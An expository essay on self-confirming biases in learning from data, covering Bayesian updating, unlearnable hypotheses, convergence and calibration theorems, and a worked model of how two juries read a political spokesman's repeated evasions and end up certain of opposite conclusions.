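# Self-confirming biases in learning from data

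## Data, histories and types

A self-confirming bias is an assumption that makes data seem to support it by affecting how a learner interprets the data or which data the learner sees. Some of these assumptions are false, and a person who holds one may collect observations for years without seeing anything that appears to count against it. Linguists, philosophers, game theorists and statisticians have all encountered the problem, mostly in separate literatures. It arises because data alone do not determine how they should be interpreted.

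*Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (Asher and Paul, 2018) gives the example of the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. To guess the sixth number, a person has to assume that the first five follow some rule. If each number is the sum of the two before it (the Fibonacci rule), the next one is 5. If the numbers count upward from 0 and every odd number appears twice, the next one is 3. Both rules fit the first five numbers. A person with no hypothesis about the pattern would have to treat every continuation as equally probable, and so could not make an educated guess.

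More data can rule out some rules but never leave only one. If the sixth number is 5, the counting rule fails. The Fibonacci rule still fits, but so does a rule that starts with 0 and 1 and then gives the number of ways of splitting one object, two objects, three objects and so on into heaps. This rule gives 7 as the next number, while the Fibonacci rule gives 8. A seventh number would distinguish these two, but infinitely many rules fit any finite run of numbers and disagree about what follows.

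### Histories and interpretive bias

The guesser arrives at what Asher and Paul call a *history*, which is a set of entities or events together with the relations that link them. The five numbers with the Fibonacci relations are one history, and the same five numbers with the counting relations are another. Outside arithmetic, the relations are usually causal (one thing brought about another), temporal (one thing came before another) or evidential (one thing is a reason to believe another). The true history is the one whose facts and relations all hold, so a history can be false even when every fact in it is correct, because its relations may be wrong.

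Small examples are common in language. Asher and Paul use the pair of sentences "Julie isn't coming. The meeting has been cancelled." Julie may be staying away because there is no meeting, or the organisers may have called off the meeting because Julie could not come. Neither sentence states the causal link, so the reader supplies it, often without noticing.

Their journalistic example is coverage of the March for Science in April 2017. The *New York Times*, *Townhall* and *Newsbusters* started from some of the same facts, including the date of the march and the controversy among scientists about it. The *Times* connected the controversy to a serious discussion of the place of science in civic life. *Townhall* connected the march to the Women's March of that January, and so to partisan politics, while *Newsbusters* set the public's interest against the scientists who refused to take part.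 The slant comes mainly from which other events each writer mentioned and how the writer connected them to the march, rather than from hostile words. The *Newsbusters* paragraph, for example, uses neutral language.

Asher and Paul use the term *interpretive bias* for the features, constraints and assumptions that lead an interpreter to select one history over another. The term is neutral. Someone who guesses 5 and turns out to be right has relied on an interpretive bias just as much as someone who guesses 3. Asher and Paul call a bias that leads to the truth, or acceptably close to it, a "truth seeking bias".

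Asher and Paul note that in statistics and machine learning, "bias" often refers instead to the gap between an estimate of a quantity and its actual value. A kitchen scale that always adds twenty grams is biased in this sense. The cook's assumption that the scale is accurate is an interpretive bias, even if the assumption is correct.

Researchers in other fields also use "bias" neutrally. Gordon and desJardins, writing about learning systems, start from Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalization to another, other than strict consistency with the examples. Among philosophers, Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, treats bias as the answer to *underdetermination*, where the evidence is compatible with several conclusions. Her main example is a flat drawing of shaded circles that looks like bumps and hollows. The image on the retina fits a flat page equally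 well, and it also fits the reverse arrangement of bumps and hollows. People see the version they do because the human visual system works as if light came from above. This rule works well in sunlight and misleads only in unusual settings such as a printed page. The opposite rule would work better for a deep-sea animal that gets much of its light from below. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, describes bias of this kind as "neither good nor bad in itself".

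The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagrees. He defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which makes every bias a fault. In *In Defense of Bias*, a reply to Johnson and two other critics, Kelly argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. Some cases support him. An admissions officer who disregards an applicant's excellent grades does not lack evidence, yet most people would call that officer biased. The neutral sense is still more useful for studying self-confirming assumptions, because the same assumption can lead to the truth in one environment and away from it in another. A definition that makes every bias an error would hide this difference, which is what needs explaining.

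### How evidence changes belief

To say that data support one history over another, one needs a measure of support. The usual one is Bayesian, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out its parts. The *prior* probability of a hypothesis is its plausibility before the evidence in question comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, Bayes's rule relates them as follows:

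P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". If H₁ and H₂ are the only possibilities, the ratio on the left is the posterior odds of H₁ and the last ratio is its prior odds. The factor in square brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio. If that ratio is 1, the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds do not change. The numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 have a probability of 1 under both the Fibonacci rule and the counting rule, so they give no reason to prefer either rule.

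Suppose that one patient in a hundred has a certain disorder, and that a medical test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who do not. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If a second, independent test is also positive, the odds rise to 100 to 99, slightly better than even.

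Every number in this calculation depends on an assumption that the test result does not supply. A doctor who believed that half of all patients had the disorder would have put the probability at 91% after a single positive result. The likelihoods also depend on assumptions because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, test outcomes bear on a diagnosis only given further hypotheses about how each disorder affects them. A doctor who suspects that the laboratory contaminates its samples, so that healthy patients test positive as often as sick ones, would use a likelihood ratio of 1 and learn nothing from the result.

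Asher and Paul make the same observation about Bayesian inference in general, and they add assumptions about which quantities are independent. Such assumptions can matter a great deal. If the laboratory ran both tests on one contaminated sample, the second positive result adds little or no evidence, but a doctor who assumes the tests are independent will multiply the odds by 10 again.

If a hypothesis has a prior of zero, its posterior is zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence. A learner who rules out the true history at the start therefore cannot come to believe it by conditioning on data. Enough evidence can overcome a low but nonzero prior, provided that the learner assigns likelihoods under which the evidence favours the truth.

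### Types and type distributions

People learn much of what they know about the world from other people, and the plausibility of a history then depends on who is telling it. For example, a buyer who asks the owner of a used car about its condition cannot see whether the owner is honest. But the buyer can think of the owner as one of many possible sellers, some honest and some not, and estimate how probable each kind is.

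The economist John Harsanyi introduced this way of thinking into game theory in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). The paper starts from two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoids this regress by treating each player as if chance had drawn them from a population of different *types*. A type covers everything relevant that distinguishes one possible player from another, including costs, financial resources and information about the opponent. Each player knows their own type but in general not the other's, and all of them know the probabilities that govern the draw, so a single probability distribution replaces the endless series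 of beliefs about beliefs.

Asher and Paul apply the idea to conversation. For them, a type is an abstract object that encodes everything about a person, including behaviour, strategies and personal biases. Nobody could list all such types, and in practice an analysis uses only the distinctions that matter to the case, such as whether a speaker is honest or dishonest.

The *type distribution* can mean either the share of each type in a population or the probabilities that a learner gives to the types. Harsanyi makes the same distinction in a footnote, where objective probabilities are long-run frequencies and a player's subjective probabilities are conveniently regarded as personal estimates of those frequencies. In the basic model the players know the true distribution, so the two are the same. Harsanyi also extends the theory to players whose distributions could not all derive from one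 source. The basic model is so tractable, though, because it assumes that everybody knows the mix of types, which a car buyer does not.

A wrong estimate can simply mean that a learner needs more observations. Suppose that an honest seller's claims turn out false one time in ten, through ordinary mistakes, and a dishonest seller's claims one time in two. One buyer thinks that four sellers in five are honest. Another, who is too trusting, thinks that ninety-nine in a hundred are. Both check a claim and find it false. The likelihood ratio of honesty to dishonesty is 1 to 5, so the first buyer's odds on honesty fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 5, a probability of 44%. The second buyer's odds fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 5, which is still 95%. After two more false claims, treated as independent, the second buyer's probability also falls to 44%, while the first buyer's falls to about 3%. The trusting buyer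 therefore needed two more observations to reach the probability that the first buyer reached after one.

That result depends on both buyers being able to check the claims and agreeing on what the seller said. Often neither condition holds. Suppose the buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident and the owner answers, "I've never had any trouble with it." A buyer who believes the owner is honest hears an indirect "no", while one who believes the owner is dishonest hears somebody avoiding the question. The two buyers then have different histories of the conversation, even though they heard the same words.

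Asher, Hunter and Paul, in *Games in linguistics*, distinguish between a conversation's *play* and its histories. The play is the part to which the speakers have uncontroversially committed themselves in public. A history is a full interpretation of the play, in which the listener has settled, for instance, whether a given sentence answers a question or evades it. The play limits how the listener can interpret it. As they remark, an emphatic "no" to a yes-or-no question does not mean "yes". But where the play allows several interpretations, the listener chooses among them using beliefs about the speaker.

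In Asher and Paul's formal model, histories and types depend on each other. For an interpreter of a given type, each assignment of types to the speakers fixes a probability distribution over histories, and each history yields a probability distribution over the speakers' types. Asher and Paul therefore define an interpretive bias in the model as a probability distribution over types. This applies the general notion of bias to conversation, where the assumptions that select a history are mostly about the people talking.

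Given this two-way dependence, the buyers' arithmetic is no longer reassuring. Learners start with a type distribution and gradually correct it with evidence, but the distribution also helps determine what that evidence is. Asher and Paul describe a press exchange about a senator's suits in which one group of listeners grows surer of the spokesman's honesty with each evasive-sounding reply. The problem can also arise without ambiguous speech, because a belief can match everything its holder will ever observe and still be false.

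Asher and Paul think it highly implausible that most people start with roughly the right assumptions, because the right beliefs about a typical conversation are a very small part of all the beliefs one could hold about it. This argument is weaker than it looks, since people do not pick their beliefs at random, but it still puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that the starting point is harmless. Asher and Paul also raise the possibility that a true history may be *unlearnable* for certain agents, and describe this as an unexplored area of research. The questions are then when a learner's assumptions turn data into support for a false history, and when more data of the same kind could correct the mistake.

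## How an interpretation can fit all the data and still be false

An interpretation of data can be coherent, fit the data seen so far, fit all the data the learner will ever see, or be true. It can have the first three properties and still be false. People easily confuse the four because an interpretation with one of them often has the others.

Coherence is the weakest requirement. In the Bayesian theory of belief, people are coherent if the probabilities they give to different events obey the laws of probability. Anyone who breaks those laws will regard some combination of bets as fair even though it is certain to lose money. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent, although Kadane expects the weather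 to prove them wrong within days. Asher and Paul use "coherence" to mean that the parts of a history connect with each other in relevant ways, as they do in a good detective novel.

If it happens to rain on the 1st and stay dry on the 2nd, the odd-and-even forecaster's beliefs also fit the data so far, though the next few days will probably refute them. The error can last much longer when all the data come from one part of the facts. Asher and Paul describe an interpreter who wants the truth and has built a consistent history that explains and predicts a large share of the facts. This interpreter can still be confidently wrong about the rest, and may lack the concepts needed to notice what is missing. Asher and Paul add that the longer such a history grows, the harder it becomes to accept another.

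Even a perfect fit with all future data does not guarantee that an interpretation is true. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who hears the results of an endless series of coin tosses. The listener must work out whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will almost certainly reveal which side the coin favours, but they have no bearing on its denomination. A listener convinced that the coin is a dime will predict the tosses exactly as well as one who correctly believes it is a quarter.

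The two histories of the coin are *observationally equivalent* for this listener, which means that they give the same probabilities to all the data the listener will see. For two such histories h₁ and h₂, and any evidence E that could arrive,

P(E | h₁) / P(E | h₂) = 1

Two hypotheses about a coin can predict the same toss results but different weights. Even a million tosses would then leave the odds between them unchanged. Statisticians call such hypotheses *nonidentifiable* from the tosses. Whether two hypotheses are equivalent depends on which data are available, and weighing the coin would show which of these is true.

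### Three ways a true history becomes unlearnable

A true history is unlearnable for a learner if the learner's beliefs will not approach it no matter how much data of the available kind arrives. This can happen in three main ways.

The learner may have ruled out the truth at the start by giving it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The exception is when the possibilities form a continuum. Someone who thinks that a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1 will normally give zero probability to each exact number, including 0.65, but can still learn that the chance is 0.65 because they give some probability to every interval around it. Learning fails when the learner gives zero probability to the truth and to everything close to it, like the person in Belot's example who starts out certain that the chance of heads is one third. Learners whose models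 leave out the truth are in the same position, often without knowing it.

Alternatively, the learner may take the true history seriously but never receive data that distinguish it from a rival. This can happen because of the subject itself, as with the coin, or because of the learner's own choices, as when a diner has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back.

Finally, the learner may discount or misread the data that would distinguish between the histories. The doctor who suspects a contaminated laboratory is throwing away good evidence if the suspicion is wrong, and readers do the same when they wrongly distrust the source of a report. A learner with the same priors and data but the right likelihoods would find the truth.

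Asher and Paul make a coarser distinction. In their model of debate, one speaker defends the true history of some facts before a jury and an opponent defends a rival history. The opponent can keep defending the rival as long as the true history is either "not learnable", meaning the first speaker cannot convince the jury of it, or "not uniquely learnable", meaning the opponent can justify the rival as an alternative. A true history with an observationally equivalent rival is not uniquely learnable, because the jury may take it seriously but will never get a reason to prefer it. A true history is not learnable for a jury that has ruled it out or that discounts the evidence for it.

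Asher and Paul give the example of a hardened climate change sceptic whose mind new facts alone will not change. The sceptic may simply not be interested in the truth. Or the sceptic may think that the alternative history explains all the data as well as climate science does, and so believe that the two histories are observationally equivalent. If they are not, the sceptic has misjudged the likelihoods, but may be unable to tell this misreading of the evidence from a case of real equivalence.

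Asher and Paul also argue that two debaters who start from different priors will eventually agree if both have access to all the facts and want the truth. They require such debaters to revise their beliefs by a shared rule. For example, if none of a debater's evidence for a claim can survive the opponent's attacks, the debater must lower the claim's probability to one half or less. When neither side has good evidence, the debaters agree by giving both histories the same probability, but neither knows which history is true.

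### An employer who never hires from one school

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 90% chance that 30% of applicants from school X would do well in the job, and a 10% chance that 70% would. The true figure is 70%, but the employer estimates that an applicant from X has a 34% chance of doing well (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%). About half of the employer's hires from other schools do well, so it never hires from X.

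The firm keeps collecting data, but only about people from other schools. The employer sees no connection between schools, so each result is equally probable under both hypotheses about X (a likelihood ratio of 1). The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis, however many people the firm hires. The employer has made no mistake in reasoning from the data, and the employer's beliefs are coherent and fit everything the firm has seen or will see.

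Now suppose that the firm takes on five applicants from X at random, and four of them do well. Each success multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. The one failure cancels one of the successes:

P(4 of 5 do well | 70%) / P(4 of 5 do well | 30%) = (7/3)⁴ × (3/7) = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

The prior odds on the truth were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 1.4 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.59. The results of these five hires raised the probability, which the results of the ten thousand others could not do. With fourteen successes in twenty hires, the probability would reach 0.99.

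The hires have to be random. If the employer had picked the five applicants with the best grades, their success would be weaker evidence about the school as a whole, and the employer would be right to give it less weight.

The same five hires would not change every employer's beliefs. An employer who started out certain of the 30% hypothesis would stay certain. An employer who gave the true hypothesis a probability of 0.1 but believed that managers write glowing reviews of everybody from X would also keep the same odds, because four good reviews out of five would then be equally probable under both hypotheses.

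### What the convergence theorems promise

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, Bayesian learners reach the truth or at least come to agree. Joseph Doob published one of the main results in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof and states its exact assumptions. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability distribution for a single observation. One of these hypotheses is true, and the observations are independent draws from its distribution. No two hypotheses have the same distribution, a condition called *identifiability*. A further technical condition allows the learner to average over the hypotheses.

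Under these assumptions, there is a set of hypotheses with a total prior probability of 1 such that, if the truth lies in that set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of the truth, however small, almost surely approaches 1 as observations accumulate. The basic idea is that long-run frequencies determine the distribution of a single observation, and under identifiability only one hypothesis has that distribution.

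Hires from other schools have the same distribution under both hypotheses about X, so identifiability fails. The theorem requires identifiability, so it does not apply to the employer, and the employer's case does not contradict it.

The restriction to a set with prior probability 1 also matters, because a learner may put all of the prior on a single hypothesis. The theorem still holds, but the set then needs to contain only that hypothesis, and the learner fails if any other is true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) therefore warns that the restriction is less harmless than it looks. Miller replies that the objection misses the point, since a sensible prior makes the set very large. If the hypotheses differ in a finite number of quantities and the prior density is positive everywhere, learning can fail only on a set of zero volume. Miller concedes that the theorem does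 not show whether any particular hypothesis belongs to that set.

Spreading the prior widely does not always ensure that a learner finds the truth. Belot reports a result that David Freedman published in 1963 about chance processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. For any true hypothesis and any false one, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet a learner who starts from it will become more and more confident of the false hypothesis. This learner has not ruled out the truth, receives data that could distinguish it from the rival, and reads those data correctly. The learner fails because of how the prior divides its weight among infinitely many alternatives. The three routes to unlearnability therefore cover the ordinary cases, but not every case.

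David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, presents it through two people who watch the same endless stream of data and assign probabilities P and Q to events in it. The theorem assumes that Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, their forecasts merge, which means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give any future event, including events about the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero. If Q gives the true probabilities, a learner who starts with P eventually forecasts as well as someone who knew the truth from the beginning.

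QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist who expects them on 89%. The coin's real chance of heads is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, and the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this coin, because both people give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, which the coin will almost surely produce. Their opinions merge because of another theorem. If each had been certain of a different chance of heads, their forecasts would never have merged.

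The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in 1993 to players who learn about each other's strategies in a repeated game. A simple way to satisfy its assumption is for each player's beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*, which means that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others are really using. In symbols, the player's probabilities are

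P = λQ + (1 − λ)R, with λ > 0

where Q is the truth and R can be anything. If P gives an event a probability of zero, then λQ must be zero for that event as well, and so Q is zero. That is absolute continuity. Players who meet this condition and respond as well as they can to their own beliefs will in time predict the course of play almost perfectly.

The employer gives the true hypothesis about school X a probability of 0.1, which is a large grain of truth, but still doesn't learn that it is true. Merging concerns only the events that the learners will observe. A colleague might give the same hypothesis a probability of 0.9. If the firm never hires from X, the two will make identical forecasts from the start about everybody it does hire, but they will always disagree about how applicants from X would have done. Similarly, players in a repeated game can predict everything that happens and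 still be wrong about how an opponent would answer a move that nobody makes.

### Certainty about one's own success

Learners might hope to catch their own errors by comparing their forecasts with what happens. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

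The theorem applies to any test set of days, as long as we decide whether to include each day before we know its weather. Let π be the forecaster's average probability of rain over the days chosen so far, and p the proportion of those days on which it rained. The forecaster assigns probability 1 to p − π approaching zero as the number of chosen days grows without limit. This is because, by the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error on each day is zero whatever happened before, so the errors should average out.

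Dawid pointed out that a coherent forecaster must put even a long run of errors down to bad luck. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. By the forecaster's own probabilities, these results are like tosses of a fair coin, so the next day is still an even bet, and a forecaster who adjusts the figures in response is incoherent. Dawid found this hard to accept, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and no sensible one would be so sure of being well calibrated. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system, which they use while it works and replace when its record is poor. He admitted that this is also incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

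Kadane saw no paradox, because a person with the kind of probabilities that the theorem assumes has already decided how to respond to every possible record, and so has no reason to change anything when a terrible one arrives. Kadane also thought that no human being could work out such probabilities in full, which suggests that the theorem describes an ideal reasoner more than it describes real forecasters. Dawid had wondered whether a coherent forecaster could build corrections for past miscalibration into the forecasts, but Oakes (1985) showed that no prior can do this.

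The result also depends on feedback. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered forecasters who do not learn the outcomes of events they regard as interchangeable. These forecasters expect to be well calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be wrong about how the data arise. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats days as independent and, after r wet days out of n, gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If wet days tend to follow wet days, the independence assumption is false, but the forecasts will still settle near the overall frequency of rain and pass a simple calibration test. They fail only when someone checks the days after rain separately. Whether a belief counts as confirmed can therefore depend on which frequencies the learner thinks to check.

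Belot turned this kind of self-assurance into a general objection to Bayesianism. Suppose a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually repeats a pattern forever. Any finite run of digits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring the learner's probability of a repeating pattern to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

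Someone who chooses the data can defeat any open-minded learner. They show digits from a repeating sequence until the learner's probability that the sequence repeats reaches one half, then digits from a non-repeating sequence until that probability falls, and so on forever. Sequences that defeat the learner are typical in the topological sense that, if two people take turns adding as many digits as they like, one of them can always make sure the sequence defeats the learner, whatever the other adds. Learners who are not open-minded also fail on infinitely many sequences. But every Bayesian learner gives a probability of zero to the set of sequences on which that learner will fail. Belot concludes that Bayesianism forbids a reasonable modesty.

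Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument works only against Bayesians who accept *countable additivity*, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who reject the rule can be as humble as they like. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that their probabilities may approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and that they cannot tell this apart from becoming certain of a truth. Huttegger (2022) notes in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* that using imprecise probabilities is another way to answer the argument. Huttegger agrees with Belot that standard probability theory cannot properly express the idea that some hypotheses lie beyond any finite investigation, and proposes a nonstandard version.

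Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's standard of modesty. They argue that his topological conditions are self-defeating because they demand extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In their view, modest scientists let new shared evidence resolve their disagreements, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem describes when this will happen. This is a sensible standard for disputes about what people will observe. It doesn't help the employer and the colleague, whose disagreement persists from a lack of shared evidence about school X rather than from stubbornness.

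Belot's objection is weakest for nonidentifiable hypotheses. He accepts that Bayesians can admit in advance that they may never learn a coin's denomination from tossing it. Similarly, the employer can see that hiring from other schools will never answer the question about X, and can decide to run a test. But an employer who has given the truth a probability of zero sees no point in a test, because they believe there is nothing to find out.

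### Confirmation bias, self-fulfilling prophecy and bootstrapping

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Some unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable, however. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a friend in Berkeley who reports that an animal walked past her house. If she says it was a coyote, it is reasonable to believe her. If she says it was a polar bear, it is reasonable to suspect a mistake and to become only slightly less sure that there are no polar bears nearby. The post suggests that people with confirmation bias are attempting this normal reasoning and getting it wrong. That may explain why they resist a single report, but it does not justify ignoring a long series of independent ones.

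People can also go wrong in how they search for evidence. Mercier and Sperber discuss an experiment in which people are told that 2, 4, 6 obeys a rule about triples of numbers and have to discover the rule. Somebody who suspects "three even numbers in ascending order" will typically try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is any three ascending numbers, the answer is "yes" under both hypotheses, so the test has a likelihood ratio of 1. Mercier and Sperber think this strategy is sound in most situations and misleads here mainly because of how the task is set up.

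Confirmation bias can lead to a self-confirming bias, but a learner can have either without the other. The person guessing the rule may try 1, 2, 3 next and discover the mistake. The employer doesn't favour any piece of evidence, and a perfectly fair reasoner with the same prior and the same hires would also stay at 0.9.

In a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a belief brings about the events that make it true. Suppose the firm does hire from school X but, expecting these people to fail, gives them no training, and only 30% do well. The employer's prediction was correct. If the employer also thinks that training would have made no difference, that belief may be false, but the firm has no data that could correct it because it trained none of these hires.

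*Epistemic bootstrapping* is an attempt to establish that a source is reliable by using only the source itself. For example, a cook whose kitchen scale always adds twenty grams reads 500 grams, concludes that the flour weighs 500 grams, and notes that the scale was right. After a hundred such readings, the cook decides that the scale is very accurate. But the readings would have matched the conclusions drawn from them on any scale, good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the cook's confidence should not have risen. The employer does not make this mistake, since the probability of the false hypothesis stays at 0.9 however many people the firm hires from other schools.

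## How assumptions about speakers confirm themselves

A car buyer who trusts the seller takes a vague reply as a "no", and may then count that "no" as a further sign of honesty. In *Strategic conversations under imperfect information* (2018), Asher and Paul formally model this loop as an *epistemic message exchange game*. "Epistemic" means that the model includes what the people in a conversation believe about each other.

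### The parts of the game

Two players take turns to speak. The game has no fixed length, because a speaker who wants an answer cannot know in advance how many times the other will evade the question. A *jury*, which may be a court, an audience or the players themselves, decides what counts as success for each player. The players and the jury each have a type, which includes their biases, and cannot see one another's types.

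What the players have said on the record is the play, and a full interpretation of it is a history. Two functions connect histories with types:

- The *interpretation function* takes a listener's type and the types of the other people involved, and gives the probability of each history.
- The *belief function* takes a listener's type and a history, and gives probabilities for the others' types and for what they plan to say.

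In court, a prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The prosecutor then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." The prosecutor thanked him and moved on. Bronston may have been indirectly denying that he ever had an account of his own, or he may have left the question unanswered. The lower court ruled for the prosecutor, but the Supreme Court ruled for Bronston. Asher and Paul argue that his reply was rational if he thought the jury might hold him only to what he said outright. It was also rational for the prosecutor not to press him if he thought the jury would treat the hint as an answer.

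Asher and Paul call the link between the two functions the *types/history correspondence*. A two-way link is not a problem in itself, since anyone who assigns probabilities to every combination of type and history can work out both functions from them. But the definitions introduce the functions separately and do not require them to come from a single set of probabilities. A listener can therefore use a belief about the speaker to choose a history, and then use that history to strengthen the belief.

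### The senator's suits

Asher and Paul's main example comes from the 2008 election campaign of Senator Coleman of Minnesota. A reporter asked his spokesman, Cullen Sheehan, whether there was a reason the senator would not say if someone else had bought him suits. Sheehan replied that "the Senator has reported every gift he has ever received". The reporter said that this was not her question. Sheehan repeated the sentence and added that the office would not respond to unnamed sources on a blog. She asked him to confirm that the senator's friend had not bought the suits, and he repeated the sentence again. He said it seven more times in the next two minutes.

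The model has two types of Sheehan. The honest type does not want to discuss the rumour, but means that the senator did not receive the suits. The dishonest type is hiding that the senator received the suits and did not declare them. The repeated sentence can be an indirect answer or background information that leaves the question open.

Two juries listen to Sheehan with different assumptions about his honesty. The undecided jury starts with a probability of 0.5 that he is honest, while the trusting jury, which may belong to his political party, starts at 0.7. The undecided jury is puzzled by his first reply, leans towards treating it as an answer when he explains about the blog, and changes its mind when he will not confirm that answer. The trusting jury takes the first reply as an answer and hears each repetition as an attempt to close a subject he has already settled.

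Asher and Paul then calculate what happens over further rounds of questions. In each round Sheehan can admit the gift, deny it or repeat his sentence. The juries differ in what they expect from him:

| | Undecided jury | Trusting jury |
|---|---|---|
| An honest Sheehan will | deny the gift in round 1, 2 or 3 | deny it in round 1, 2 or 3, or never answer directly |
| A dishonest Sheehan will | admit the gift in round 1, 2 or 3, or never answer directly | admit it in round 1, 2 or 3 |
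| Probability of honesty at the start | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After one repetition | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| After two repetitions | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| After three repetitions | 0 | 1 |

Each jury regards the options in a cell as equally probable. For the trusting jury, an honest Sheehan has a 3/4 chance of repeating himself in the first round and a dishonest one a 2/3 chance. The likelihood ratio is 9/8, and the odds on honesty rise from 7/3 to 21/8, a probability of 0.72. For the undecided jury the two chances are the other way round, so the ratio is 8/9 and the probability falls. (Asher and Paul print 0.476 and 0.404 for the undecided jury, because of a small slip in their arithmetic. They stop after two repetitions, but the last row follows from the same expectations.)

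The juries hear the same words and both follow Bayes's rule, but they end up certain of opposite conclusions. They diverge because the undecided jury thinks that only a dishonest spokesman would keep avoiding the question, while the trusting jury thinks that only an honest one would. Their different priors are not the cause. If the trusting jury kept its prior of 0.7 but shared the undecided jury's expectations, its trust would fall to 0.67, then 0.61, then zero. Asher and Paul explain in words why a trusting jury might think as it does, but in the calculation they assume the juries' expectations rather than derive them.

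The numbers also depend on other choices. Neither jury allows for a dishonest Sheehan who lies and denies the gift, so a plain "no" would make both certain he is honest. In *Games in linguistics*, Asher and colleagues have the trusting jury expect much more strongly that an honest Sheehan will never answer directly, and its trust then rises faster, to 0.78 after one repetition and 0.87 after two.

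### Counting a reading as evidence

To test whether trust can reinforce itself, we have to remove the difference in expectations. If honest and dishonest spokesmen are equally likely to give the ambiguous reply, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Bayes's rule leaves every listener's trust unchanged, however often the spokesman repeats the reply.

Trust can still rise if the listener first settles what the reply meant and then treats that reading as something they heard. Suppose that an honest spokesman who gives the reply means it as an answer 80% of the time, and a dishonest one 30% of the time. Otherwise he means to evade the question. A listener who gives honesty a probability of 0.8 should think it 70% probable that the reply was an answer:

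0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

This listener decides that it was an answer and updates on that. The odds on honesty go from 4 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 10.7

Trust has risen from 0.8 to 0.91. A second identical reply, read in the same way, takes it to 0.97.

The correct calculation keeps both readings open. If the reply was an answer, the probability of honesty is 0.91. If it was an evasion, the probability is 0.53. Weighted by the chances of the two readings, these average out at the original figure:

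0.70 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.53 ≈ 0.80

The listener has used the same belief twice, first to choose a reading of the reply and again when counting that reading as evidence. A suspicious listener who starts at 0.2 makes the same mistake in the other direction. This listener thinks an evasion is more probable, treats the reply as one, and drops to 0.07 and then 0.02. With these figures, trust rises if it starts above 0.4 and falls if it starts below.

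A reading can be real evidence if something other than trust in the speaker supports it. For example, if the listener finds a document in which the spokesman tells a colleague that he meant "no", the listener has learned something new.

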